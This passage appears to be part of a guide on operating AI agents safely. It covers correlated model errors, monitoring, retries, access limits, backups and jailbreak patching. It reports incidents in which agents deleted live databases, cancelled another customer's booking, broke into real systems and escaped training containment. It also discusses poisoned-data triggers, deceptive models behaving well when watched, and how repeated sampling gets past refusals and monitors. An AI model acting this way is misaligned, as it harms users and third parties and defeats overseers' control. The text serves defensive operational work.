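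Using different models helps, but less than one might hope, because their errors are still correlated. In the same study, errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

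*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

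Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that. They ran 38 models five times on each question and used the other models' answers to estimate how often a given pair would agree by chance. They then calculated

excess agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

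They also measured how similarly the models wrote, by compressing two models' texts together to see how much they had in common. Excess agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. An operator who wants a second opinion has some reason to choose a model that writes differently, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

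Models that judge other models' work, as many monitors do, also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading AI judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. Pairing a leading judge with an openly available one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the leading judges were more accurate on that test, so a more independent judge may also be less accurate.

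### What a vote can gain

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated votes among the programs that passed a basic check. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain.

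A vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outnumbered. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

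No voting rule can choose a right answer if every model's answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models in its pool failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%.

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't reveal this limit. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one wrong question in common. All three might fail on the same question, and each might fail alone on one other. Or each pair might fail together on a different question, with no question that all three get wrong. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases. In Chen's data, an estimate based on pairs put the rate at which all the models fail together at about 2%, less than half the true rate. An operator who relies on several models should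 count how often all of them fail on the same case.

### Retries after a block or a refusal

Replacing a flagged action can backfire if the system keeps trying until something passes. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and the agent, misled by a label, proposes the same deletion every time. If the monitor's misses are independent, then

P(harm within k attempts) = 1 − 0.8^k.

The chance that the deletion goes through is 20% with one attempt, 49% with three and 67% with five. With unlimited retries, it would almost certainly go through eventually. The same system works well against a random mistake, because the next proposal is nearly always harmless.

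A system should therefore allow only a few retries and change something before each one. Claude Code's auto mode does both. When it blocks an action, its explanation may give the agent a fact it lacked, which a plain retry can't do.

Retrying after a refusal carries a similar risk. Jones and colleagues point out that repeatedly sampling a query that the model mostly refuses can produce useful harmful instructions. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Some software automatically resends a request when it can't use the answer. If it treats refusals as unusable, it raises the risk without any effort from an attacker. A safer rule is to let a refusal stand unless a person, or a check that doesn't depend on the model, has confirmed that the request is harmless.

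### Changing the input between samples

If the same input keeps producing the same failure, a natural next step is to change it slightly. SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence that Robey and colleagues published in 2023, made several copies of a request, changed some characters at random in each, and had the model answer all of them. It then returned an answer that agreed with the majority on whether the jailbreak had worked.

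The method was designed for jailbreaks that contain a string of apparent nonsense, which an automated search has tuned character by character. Suppose such a string works only if all 80 of its characters are intact, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. The string survives in 0.9^80, or about 0.02%, of the copies. SmoothLLM did very well against these attacks in early tests. In later tests, including those in the 2024 benchmark JailbreakBench, it gave much weaker protection against jailbreaks written in ordinary prose, which a model can still understand when some characters have changed.

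A change helps only if it affects the cause of the failure. Rewording a prompt, for example, doesn't correct a false label in a database. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying prompt style made little difference to shared mistakes in code. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the possible gain with mixed prompts and 42% with a single type. Rewording can also introduce a failure, as some of Angell and colleagues' rewordings did.

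For accidents, changing the facts available to the agent is usually more useful. A program can check whether the database is live and give the agent the answer before its next attempt. For a suspected injection, the operator can remove the document that contains it and see whether the agent still tries to take the action.

### Choosing the best of many

Teams also take many samples to get better work, scoring each attempt and keeping the best. This can make a rare harmful shortcut much more common among the attempts they keep. Suppose only 4% of an agent's attempts to fix a hard bug pass all the tests honestly. Another 1% pass because the agent deleted the records that made the tests fail, and the rest don't pass.

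With a single attempt, the chance of the harmful shortcut is 1%. With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The scoring can't distinguish honest passes from harmful ones, and one passing attempt in five is harmful, so

P(the chosen attempt is harmful) = 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 18%.

The agent is no more likely to delete records in any one attempt than before, but the selection has made the deletion 18 times as likely to reach the user. On a harder task, where honest passes are as rare as harmful ones, about half of the selected attempts would be harmful.

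The danger is greatest when the score measures only whether the task succeeded, because an attempt can then do damage and still be chosen. The harmful successes in VERIHARM-BENCH are of this kind. A team can reduce the risk by checking for damage before it ranks the attempts. In this example, counting the records before and after each attempt would remove the harmful ones, leaving only attempts that succeeded without doing damage. This protects only against the kinds of damage the team thought to check for.

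### Use repeated runs to tell chance from circumstance

An operator can find out whether an agent is more like Agent A or Agent B by running it several times in each of many situations. Each run should start from the same point, on an isolated copy of the system. If there are K situations with m runs each, and x_i is the number of harmful runs in situation i, then

failure rate p = (x_1 + … + x_K) / (K × m)

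joint failure rate q = average of x_i(x_i − 1) / (m(m − 1))

repeat rate r = q / p.

The joint failure rate is the share of pairs of runs from the same situation in which both runs did harm. It estimates the chance that both fail in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The repeat rate is the chance that a second run does harm given that the first one did. The failures look random if the repeat rate is close to the overall failure rate, and depend on the situation if it is close to 100%.

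Suppose a team runs 200 situations ten times each and finds 40 harmful runs, a failure rate of 2%. The table shows three ways those 40 failures might be distributed.

| Where the 40 harmful runs occurred | Joint failure rate | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 situations failed once and 4 failed twice | 0.04% | 2.2% |
| 10 situations failed once and 3 failed every time | 1.5% | 75% |
| 4 situations failed every time | 2% | 100% |

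A second sample would remove nearly all the harm in the top row and none in the bottom row, where the team should examine the four situations instead. In the middle row, the team should take a second sample and also examine the four situations.

If failures are very rare, this takes too many runs, and the operator can instead start from failures that have already happened. The operator restores each failed run to the point just before the harmful step and reruns it from there 20 times. The average share of harmful reruns, not counting the original run, directly estimates the repeat rate if the collection is a fair sample of the failures that occur. Complaints and news reports are probably not a fair sample, because serious cases are more likely to be reported.

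When a failure repeats, the operator can look for the cause as Wang and colleagues did, by changing one thing at a time. If the deletions stop once the agent learns that the database is live, the cause was probably a false belief. The operator should record the overall failure rate as well as the repeat rate, because Fortuna and Bertalanič warn that making an agent more erratic can lower the correlation between its errors without reducing the error they share. Some of their runs also used different versions of the prompt, which made answers within a run look more alike. The operator should therefore keep the prompt and the model version fixed unless testing them.

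Repeated runs can't prove that two samples will almost never fail together. By the rule of three, showing that joint failures happen in fewer than one in a million pairs of runs would take about three million independent pairs with none. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes the same objection to claims of independence in software that must almost never fail. Repeated runs also cover only the situations in the test, so they can miss a hidden trigger as easily as any other test can.

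## Limit what an agent can reach and make its actions reversible

A hidden trigger that gets through every test will do little damage if the agent can't reach anything valuable. An agent can't delete a live database without its password, whether a trigger, a jailbreak or a wrong label led it to try. The cause of a failure therefore matters less for access limits than for monitoring and resampling. It still matters a little, because some causes lead an agent to look for another way in.

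In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the principle of **least privilege**: every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. They said its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Control researchers now use it against deceptive models.

### Choosing the limits

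Test and live systems should have separate data and passwords. In the reconstruction of the Replit case, giving the tests a temporary database was enough to stop the wipes. The separation fails if the test machine also holds a password that works on the live system.

A credential, such as a password or an access token, can be limited to one place or to certain operations, and it can expire. If an agent needs access to a live site for half an hour a month, issuing a new half-hour token for each job leaves the site exposed for six hours a year, compared with all 8,760 hours for a permanent token. Expiry doesn't prevent harm during the job.

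Agents shouldn't choose their own access. Anthropic describes an internal session in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the permission classifier caught the mismatch.

Network limits let an agent connect only to listed addresses. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of what is allowed to lists of what is forbidden. People complain when a missing permission stops legitimate work, but a missing prohibition leaves a gap that may go unnoticed. A permitted address can still be too broad. In another session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Many software companies would have to allow that site for ordinary work, so they would also need to limit which accounts on it can receive uploads.

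A cap limits how much an agent can do before a person has to step in. In the case of the $2,400 cloud bill, a cap of $50 a month would have blocked the $375-a-month database on the first day. The cap should apply to total spending, since forty purchases of $10 cost more than one of $375. Companies can also cap destructive actions. One of Anthropic's agents tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The classifier stopped it, but if it hadn't, a cap of 20 pods an hour would have left about 99% untouched after the first hour.

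### Slow deletion and separate backups

**Delayed deletion**, or soft deletion, hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which someone can restore it. The wait must be longer than it takes people to notice the loss. With a 48-hour delay, records that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday are permanently erased by 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff return. A seven-day delay would cover the weekend.

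Backups also protect against damage that isn't a deletion, such as an agent overwriting good records with wrong ones. If a company makes a backup every T hours and the damage happens at a random time, then

average loss = T / 2 hours of work.

Restoring from a daily backup loses 12 hours of work on average and 24 at most, if someone notices the error at once. An error that goes unnoticed for three weeks will be in every backup from those weeks, so the company also needs older copies.

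The agent must not be able to delete or overwrite the backups, which usually means keeping them in a separate account with its own password. The agent can safely add new copies if it can't remove old ones.

Some actions can't be undone, such as leaking a password or sending an email that a customer has already read. For these, the delay has to come before the action, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. For a large payment, the agent can prepare everything and leave the last step to a person.

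### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS lost its live database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later, before knowing whether the data could be recovered. After the recovery, the hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both companies have an interest in who gets the blame, but their accounts agree on most of the facts.

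The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, its interface for programs, which deleted the live volume within nine seconds.

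When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of what led to the action. If this one is right, the agent was overeager in searching for a token outside its task, and it made an honest mistake about which volume the request would delete. Neither account mentions an attacker.

The backups seemed to be gone too. According to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume, and the newest other copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered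 the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but for more than a day PocketOS could not know that it would get the data back.

The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be limited. Crane writes that they couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower tokens, including some for a single project and environment, but its set-up process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. The narrower tokens limit where an agent can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention one that would only let it change domains. If the domains belonged to the live site, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume.

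The table shows how each limit would probably have worked on its own.

| Limit | Would it have saved the data? |
|---|---|
| Token for staging only | Yes, but it couldn't have managed domains for the live site |
| Token for domain changes only | Yes, but Railway may not have offered one |
| Token stored where the agent couldn't read it | Yes, unless the agent found another |
| Request for confirmation | Only if the agent couldn't confirm it itself |
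| Daily backup in another account | Mostly, with up to a day's bookings lost |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes, because PocketOS noticed within minutes |

The delay is the limit most likely to have been enough on its own, because it works however the agent got the token. Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems by hand, already had a 48-hour delay, but the API erased volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. Even with a delay, the site would have been down until somebody restored the database. A delay would also give little protection against a hostile agent that could use the same token to end it early.

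### Keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data

Besides limiting an agent's credentials and connections, a designer can defend against prompt injection by limiting what the text the agent reads can influence. CaMeL, presented by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two language models and an ordinary program.

For example, a user might ask an assistant to send the latest invoice to the accountant whose address is in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

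1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, find the invoice, send it.
2. The second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these labels against fixed rules.

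An instruction in the notes to send a list of passwords has no effect, because no step in the program does that. An attacker could still replace the accountant's address with another. The label would then show that the address came from a document outsiders can edit, and a rule can block the email or require the user's approval.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks that includes prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. People have to write and update its rules, and they may start approving its requests without reading them.

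Later designs vary in how strictly they separate the planning model from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and can hide untrusted text from the planning model. Separation reduces performance more when an agent works through a screen, because the agent can't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a model plan every branch of a task before it saw the screen. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

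These designs help much less with accidents such as the Replit deletion, which involved no untrusted data. A fixed plan might have helped PocketOS, because a plan written before the agent ran into the credential mismatch would be very unlikely to include deleting a volume. The task would probably have stopped with an error, unless the system let the model write a new plan.

### Harm within the permitted scope

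Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent, OpenClaw running on Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the gym's booking API didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user up to third. The user, who hadn't asked for that, told the agent to reverse it, but the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

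The API allowed the cancellation, but neither the user nor the other customer had authorised it. According to Lu and Bengio, the agent could use operations that the normal booking page didn't offer. PocketOS had a similar problem, because Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard but not those made through its API. Companies often put protections in the interface that people see, but an agent may use a different one. An operator should therefore compare what the two interfaces allow before giving an agent access to either.

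Railway now offers agents a connector with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Fixing the set of tools removes many dangerous operations, but Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. For example, an agent whose work includes deleting old test projects needs a tool for deleting projects, and it may delete the wrong project.

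The operator can narrow the scope further, for example by letting a booking agent cancel only reservations in its user's name. But the agent still needs enough access to do its job. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send replies, and some of them may quote the wrong price. Within the permitted scope, the operator has to rely on monitoring and on being able to undo the damage.

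### Limits that exist only on paper

In Anthropic's security exercises, agents had to find hidden information. A configuration error had left the machines online, although the prompts described them as offline. Lu and Bengio explain that outside companies ran the exercises and that the instructions didn't limit where the agents could search. The agents treated real systems as part of the exercise and broke into those of three organisations. Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed its records.

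The false statement may have been worse than no statement, because it gave the agents a reason to dismiss signs that their targets were real. An operator can check that internet access is blocked by having a program on the machine try to open an outside web page. The check runs before each session, because configurations change, and the session starts only if the attempt fails.

PocketOS also relied on a limit that was not enforced. Crane thought the token was for managing domains, and Railway's set-up process did not warn that it could also delete volumes. The surest way to find out what a token permits is to try an operation it should not allow on something worthless, such as deleting an empty test volume.

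Users also remove limits that do work. When Claude Code runs with manual approval instead of auto mode, it asks before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), but users can write "allow-rules" that let chosen commands run without approval. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as Python. Allowing a language is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or contact a database. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

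These figures don't measure how often harm occurred, and some users may have been working in isolated environments where broad rules are reasonable. But an operator can't assume the default settings are still in force. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. People who have to answer hundreds of questions a day from a tool learn to switch the questions off.

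Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, but narrower ones still take effect before the classifier checks anything. Even a rule that allows only a project's test command can be dangerous. In the Replit case, running the tests wiped the records, and such a rule would have let the command run without the classifier checking it. It is safer to set the limit in the database itself. If the agent's database account can't delete anything, changing a setting on a developer's laptop won't let the agent delete records.

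### How OpenAI contains models in training

OpenAI has stronger reasons than most companies to prepare for a model that works against its limits, because its research models broke out of an isolated evaluation in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the containment the company now uses. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

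OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. During research, it doesn't yet count on a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models inside three barriers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI monitors everything these models produce. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

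OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, output also stops. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's recommendations, that a system should refuse access unless it is clearly permitted.

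An incident on 20 September shows why it matters how quickly an agent can be stopped. A research agent got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a stop control had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

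Once OpenAI's employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. Isolation can no longer be the main safeguard, so the company depends more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's training. Most businesses that use agents are in this position from the first day, because their agents are useless without access to real systems. They can still set up several independent barriers, but they can rarely isolate their agents completely.

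### What an adversary and a mistake each demand

The difference between accidents and attacks affects how many gaps an operator has to close. Suppose an agent could reach the live database in ten ways, and two of them account for 95% of accidents: a test configuration that points to the live system and a password left in the project folder. Closing those two would prevent about 95% of accidents, provided the agent doesn't look for another way.

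An adversary does look. If there are k open routes and the adversary has a 30% chance of finding each one, independently, then

P(at least one way in) = 1 − 0.7^k.

| Routes still open | Adversary's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 10 | 97% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Closing the two common routes barely affects the adversary, and closing the last one matters more than closing the first six. The operator also has to work hard to find all ten routes before the adversary does. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its containment, and they still found ways through it. This work can also delay training. In August, OpenAI said it had halted some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to 日本時事新聞.

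Protecting against honest mistakes takes much less work. In a few days, a small company can often give its tests their own database, remove forgotten access tokens, turn on delayed deletion and practise restoring a backup. None of this requires a complete list of the routes an agent could take into a system, because a recovery plan also covers routes that nobody thought of.

Overeager actions fall between the two. The PocketOS agent had no hostile aim, but when it lacked a token it searched for one, much as an attacker would. Blocking one route may therefore lead an overeager agent to try another. An operator can reduce this risk by removing stray credentials from everything the agent can read. When a block is deliberate, the operator can also tell the agent so clearly and give it a permitted way to ask for access.

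An adversary can also defeat a recovery plan that works well for mistakes. Restoring a database doesn't undo the theft of a copy. A hostile agent that expects the company to use its backups may attack them first, or corrupt records slowly until every good copy has expired. A mistake normally does neither, although it can destroy the backups if they share a volume with the data. A recent copy in another account and a practised restoration are usually enough to recover from mistakes, but to recover from an adversary's actions the company also needs copies that nobody can alter for months, under credentials that neither the agent nor the people who run it hold.

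## Estimate the remaining risk and respond to a caught failure

Some harm will get past even good safeguards, so an operator has to decide whether the amount is acceptable. For each cause of failure,

remaining harm = N × m × r × a,

where N is the number of harmful actions the agent attempts and m is the share that the monitor misses. Of the missed actions, r is the share that a second sample repeats. Of the repeated ones, a is the share that access limits fail to prevent or make reversible.

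### One month at an invented company

Suppose a software company's coding agents take one million actions a month, and a monitor checks each one. If the monitor allows a risky action, the agent chooses again from the same point, and the action runs only if both choices would have the same effect. The figures in the table are illustrative. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, and the software company assumes it also applies to honest mistakes and chance slips.

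| Cause | Harmful attempts | Monitor misses | Second sample repeats | Limits fail to contain | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | 100 | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Overeager action | 50 | 17% | 50% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Chance slip | 50 | 17% | 2% | 10% | 0.02 |
| Prompt injection that fools the agent | 10 | 50% | 90% | 20% | 0.9 |
| Jailbreak by a contractor | 2 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 0.4 |
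| Trigger from poisoned data | 10 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 2.0 |

The total is about 5.2 harmful actions a month. The monitor shares the agent's blind spot for the trigger, so it misses all ten triggered actions, compared with 17 of the 100 honest mistakes. The triggered actions cause harm more often than the mistakes, partly because access limits contain less of the harm when somebody planned it.

The table has no row for deliberate deception because nobody has a usable estimate of how often it happens. A cautious operator can add a row that assumes the monitor and the second sample stop nothing, to see how much harm could occur with only the access limits in place.

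The operator should also multiply each result by the cost of one such failure. If restoring a database costs €2,000, then 1.5 deletions a month cost €3,000. A leak of customer records that costs €500,000 and happens once in ten years averages about €4,200 a month.

### Measure each safeguard on what the others let through

The multiplication is correct only if each rate comes from cases that got past the earlier safeguards. Suppose that 20 of the 100 honest mistakes come from a wrong label on a database and 80 from the agent misreading a file name. The monitor checks the same label, so it misses 15 of the label mistakes but only 2 of the others. A second sample repeats every label mistake and one in ten of the misreadings. Then

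repeat rate for all mistakes = (20 + 8) / 100 = 28%

repeat rate for mistakes the monitor missed = (15 + 0.2) / 17 ≈ 89%.

An operator who used the 28% figure would expect about 5 mistakes to get past both safeguards, but the true number is about 15. The table uses the second rate, rounded to 90%.

Access limits need the same treatment, since the person who set the agent's permissions may have relied on the same wrong label.

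Measuring the later safeguards takes many test cases. Only 15% of honest mistakes reach the access limits, so a team would have to start with about 650 to test the limits on 100. The team can save effort by collecting cases the monitor is known to miss and using them to test the other two safeguards.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were. "Accidents" are honest mistakes, overeager actions and chance slips.

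| Change | Remaining harm per month |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.2 |
| Monitor misses 9% of accidents | 4.3 |
| Monitor misses 30% of accidents | 6.7 |
| Monitor misses 81% of accidents | 12.7 |
| No second sample | 6.8 |
| No triggered actions | 3.2 |
| 100 triggered actions | 23.2 |
| Access limits fail twice as often | 10.5 |
| No access limits | 36.0 |

Access limits matter most in this example because they reduce the harm from every cause. The second sample matters least, since it removes little except chance slips and some overeager actions.

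Moving from 9% to 30%, the range that reflects the uncertainty in Anthropic's figure, changes the total by about 2.4. Ji and colleagues measured the 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests, so a company whose users write many vague requests could do much worse than 17%.

The company knows least about the number of triggered actions. It has no data to support an estimate of ten a month rather than zero or 100. An average of ten a month could also mean 120 on one day and none for the rest of the year, which could overwhelm the staff who restore the backups. Spending another month refining its estimate of the monitor's miss rate would not reduce this uncertainty.

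### Four thousand false alarms

The monitor also flags harmless actions. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on real work, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms in a million actions. It would also catch 83 of the 100 honest mistakes, so for those mistakes

share of alarms that are real = 83 / (83 + 4,000) ≈ 2%.

The other causes in the table add about 88 real alarms and raise the share of alarms that are real to about 4%. The share is this low, even though the monitor wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless actions, because harmful actions are rare. Overlooking that rarity is known as the **base-rate fallacy**. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described the problem for network intrusion detectors, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, cites his work. For half of the alarms to be real in the calculation above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall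 to about 1 in 12,000.

Reviewing each of the 4,083 alarms for three minutes would take about 204 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Anthropic says a false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode leads to a single retry, and repeated blocks end the run if nobody is available to answer. Handling alarms this way saves labour, but the 83 real mistakes might go unreviewed. The company could have someone read the blocks that involve live systems, plus a small random sample of the rest.

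OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system, which sends only the most serious alarms to staff. Detectors that need little computing power check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

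The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when an alarm is rare and the possible harm is severe. If the invented company applied the rule to every alarm, its staff would have to make about 136 of these decisions a day.

### What one caught case implies

A real alarm is also evidence of harm that nobody noticed. If the monitor misses a share m of similar cases, then on average

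missed cases per caught case = m / (1 − m).

At a 17% miss rate, the monitor misses about one case for every five it catches, and at 99% it misses 99 for every one it catches. One caught triggered action may therefore indicate a much larger problem than one caught honest mistake.

If the failure was a chance slip, the operator mainly needs a better estimate of how often such slips happen. One slip in a million actions is consistent with a true rate from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million, so the operator should keep counting slips for several months before deciding whether to add another safeguard.

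An honest mistake usually calls for removing the hazard. The operator corrects the label, looks for other mislabeled databases, and checks whether earlier sessions relied on the wrong label. After an overeager action, the operator should also look for other tasks where an obstacle might lead the agent to do something similar.

### Patch a jailbreak and act on the account

A successful jailbreak is likely to be used again, so the response has to be quick. The operator can suspend the account that used it and search other accounts' records for the same technique, while the developer updates the classifier that should have stopped it.

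Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a defence can learn from a few examples. They used six kinds of jailbreak against three models. For each kind, they took a successful attack and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones with different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a classifier on these attacks and harmless requests. After one real example of each kind, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 for altered versions of the attacks.

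The generated examples accounted for much of the gain. The average success rate across both groups of attacks fell from 12% when the classifier trained only on the original examples to about 1.3% when it trained with the full set of generated ones. Another defence, which searched for patterns in the text, worked well on the original kinds of attack but weakened much more on altered versions.

The models in this experiment are now old, and the method assumes that somebody discovers a successful jailbreak soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues also warn against relying on the method where a single answer could do great harm. It is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges, because the developer has time to respond.

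*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which the security company Sangfor uses in a commercial product to update a small classifier that screens requests and answers. A person confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. AI agents then generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them, and retrain the classifier. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and a human team took over.

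A good patch can also reduce false alarms. Among role-play requests, the original classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones but flagged 67% of the harmless ones. After the update for role-play, it caught 98% of the harmful ones and flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless training examples resembled the attacks, so the classifier could learn that role-play alone is not a sign of harm.

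These times are counted from when a person confirms the threat. If nobody notices a jailbreak for two weeks, cutting the repair time from 65 hours to 16 shortens the total exposure by only about 12%. The system also handles only single requests and exchanges, so its results don't show that a company could repair a monitor for long agent sessions as quickly.

Fast updates create new risks. An attacker might try to plant misleading examples in the retraining data, which is one reason Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step. They also retrain from the original base model each time, so they can discard a bad update completely. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software can have the same effect as a jailbreak even when the classifier is sound. A team should therefore test the whole updated system with the settings it will run with.

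### Distrust a model with a trigger and its relatives

If an investigation finds a trigger, removing the trigger phrase from one document doesn't remove the behaviour the model has already learned. A filter for the phrase can help for a few days, but the model may have learned other triggers from the same training data.

The operator should stop using the model for important work and find out where the poisoned examples came from. It should also check other models built on the same base or trained on the same examples, including the monitor. The trigger may also appear in old records of sessions where the harm went unnoticed. The safest repair is to return to a version of the model from before the poisoning and retrain it without the suspect data. Training the poisoned model further on clean data is less reliable because the behaviour may persist. A company that rents its model can't make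 either of these repairs itself, so it should inform the developer and switch to an unrelated model.

### Treat good behaviour as weak evidence after signs of a hidden aim

A long clean record is strong evidence against frequent random failures. If an agent does harm by chance in one session out of 1,000, the probability of 10,000 clean sessions is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.005%.

But a deceptive model that behaves well until it expects to go unnoticed could also have a close to 100% chance of producing 10,000 clean sessions, in which case the record would be almost useless for distinguishing it from an honest model. Sessions in which the model had a real opportunity to do harm and no reason to expect detection are better evidence, although it is hard to know what the model expected.

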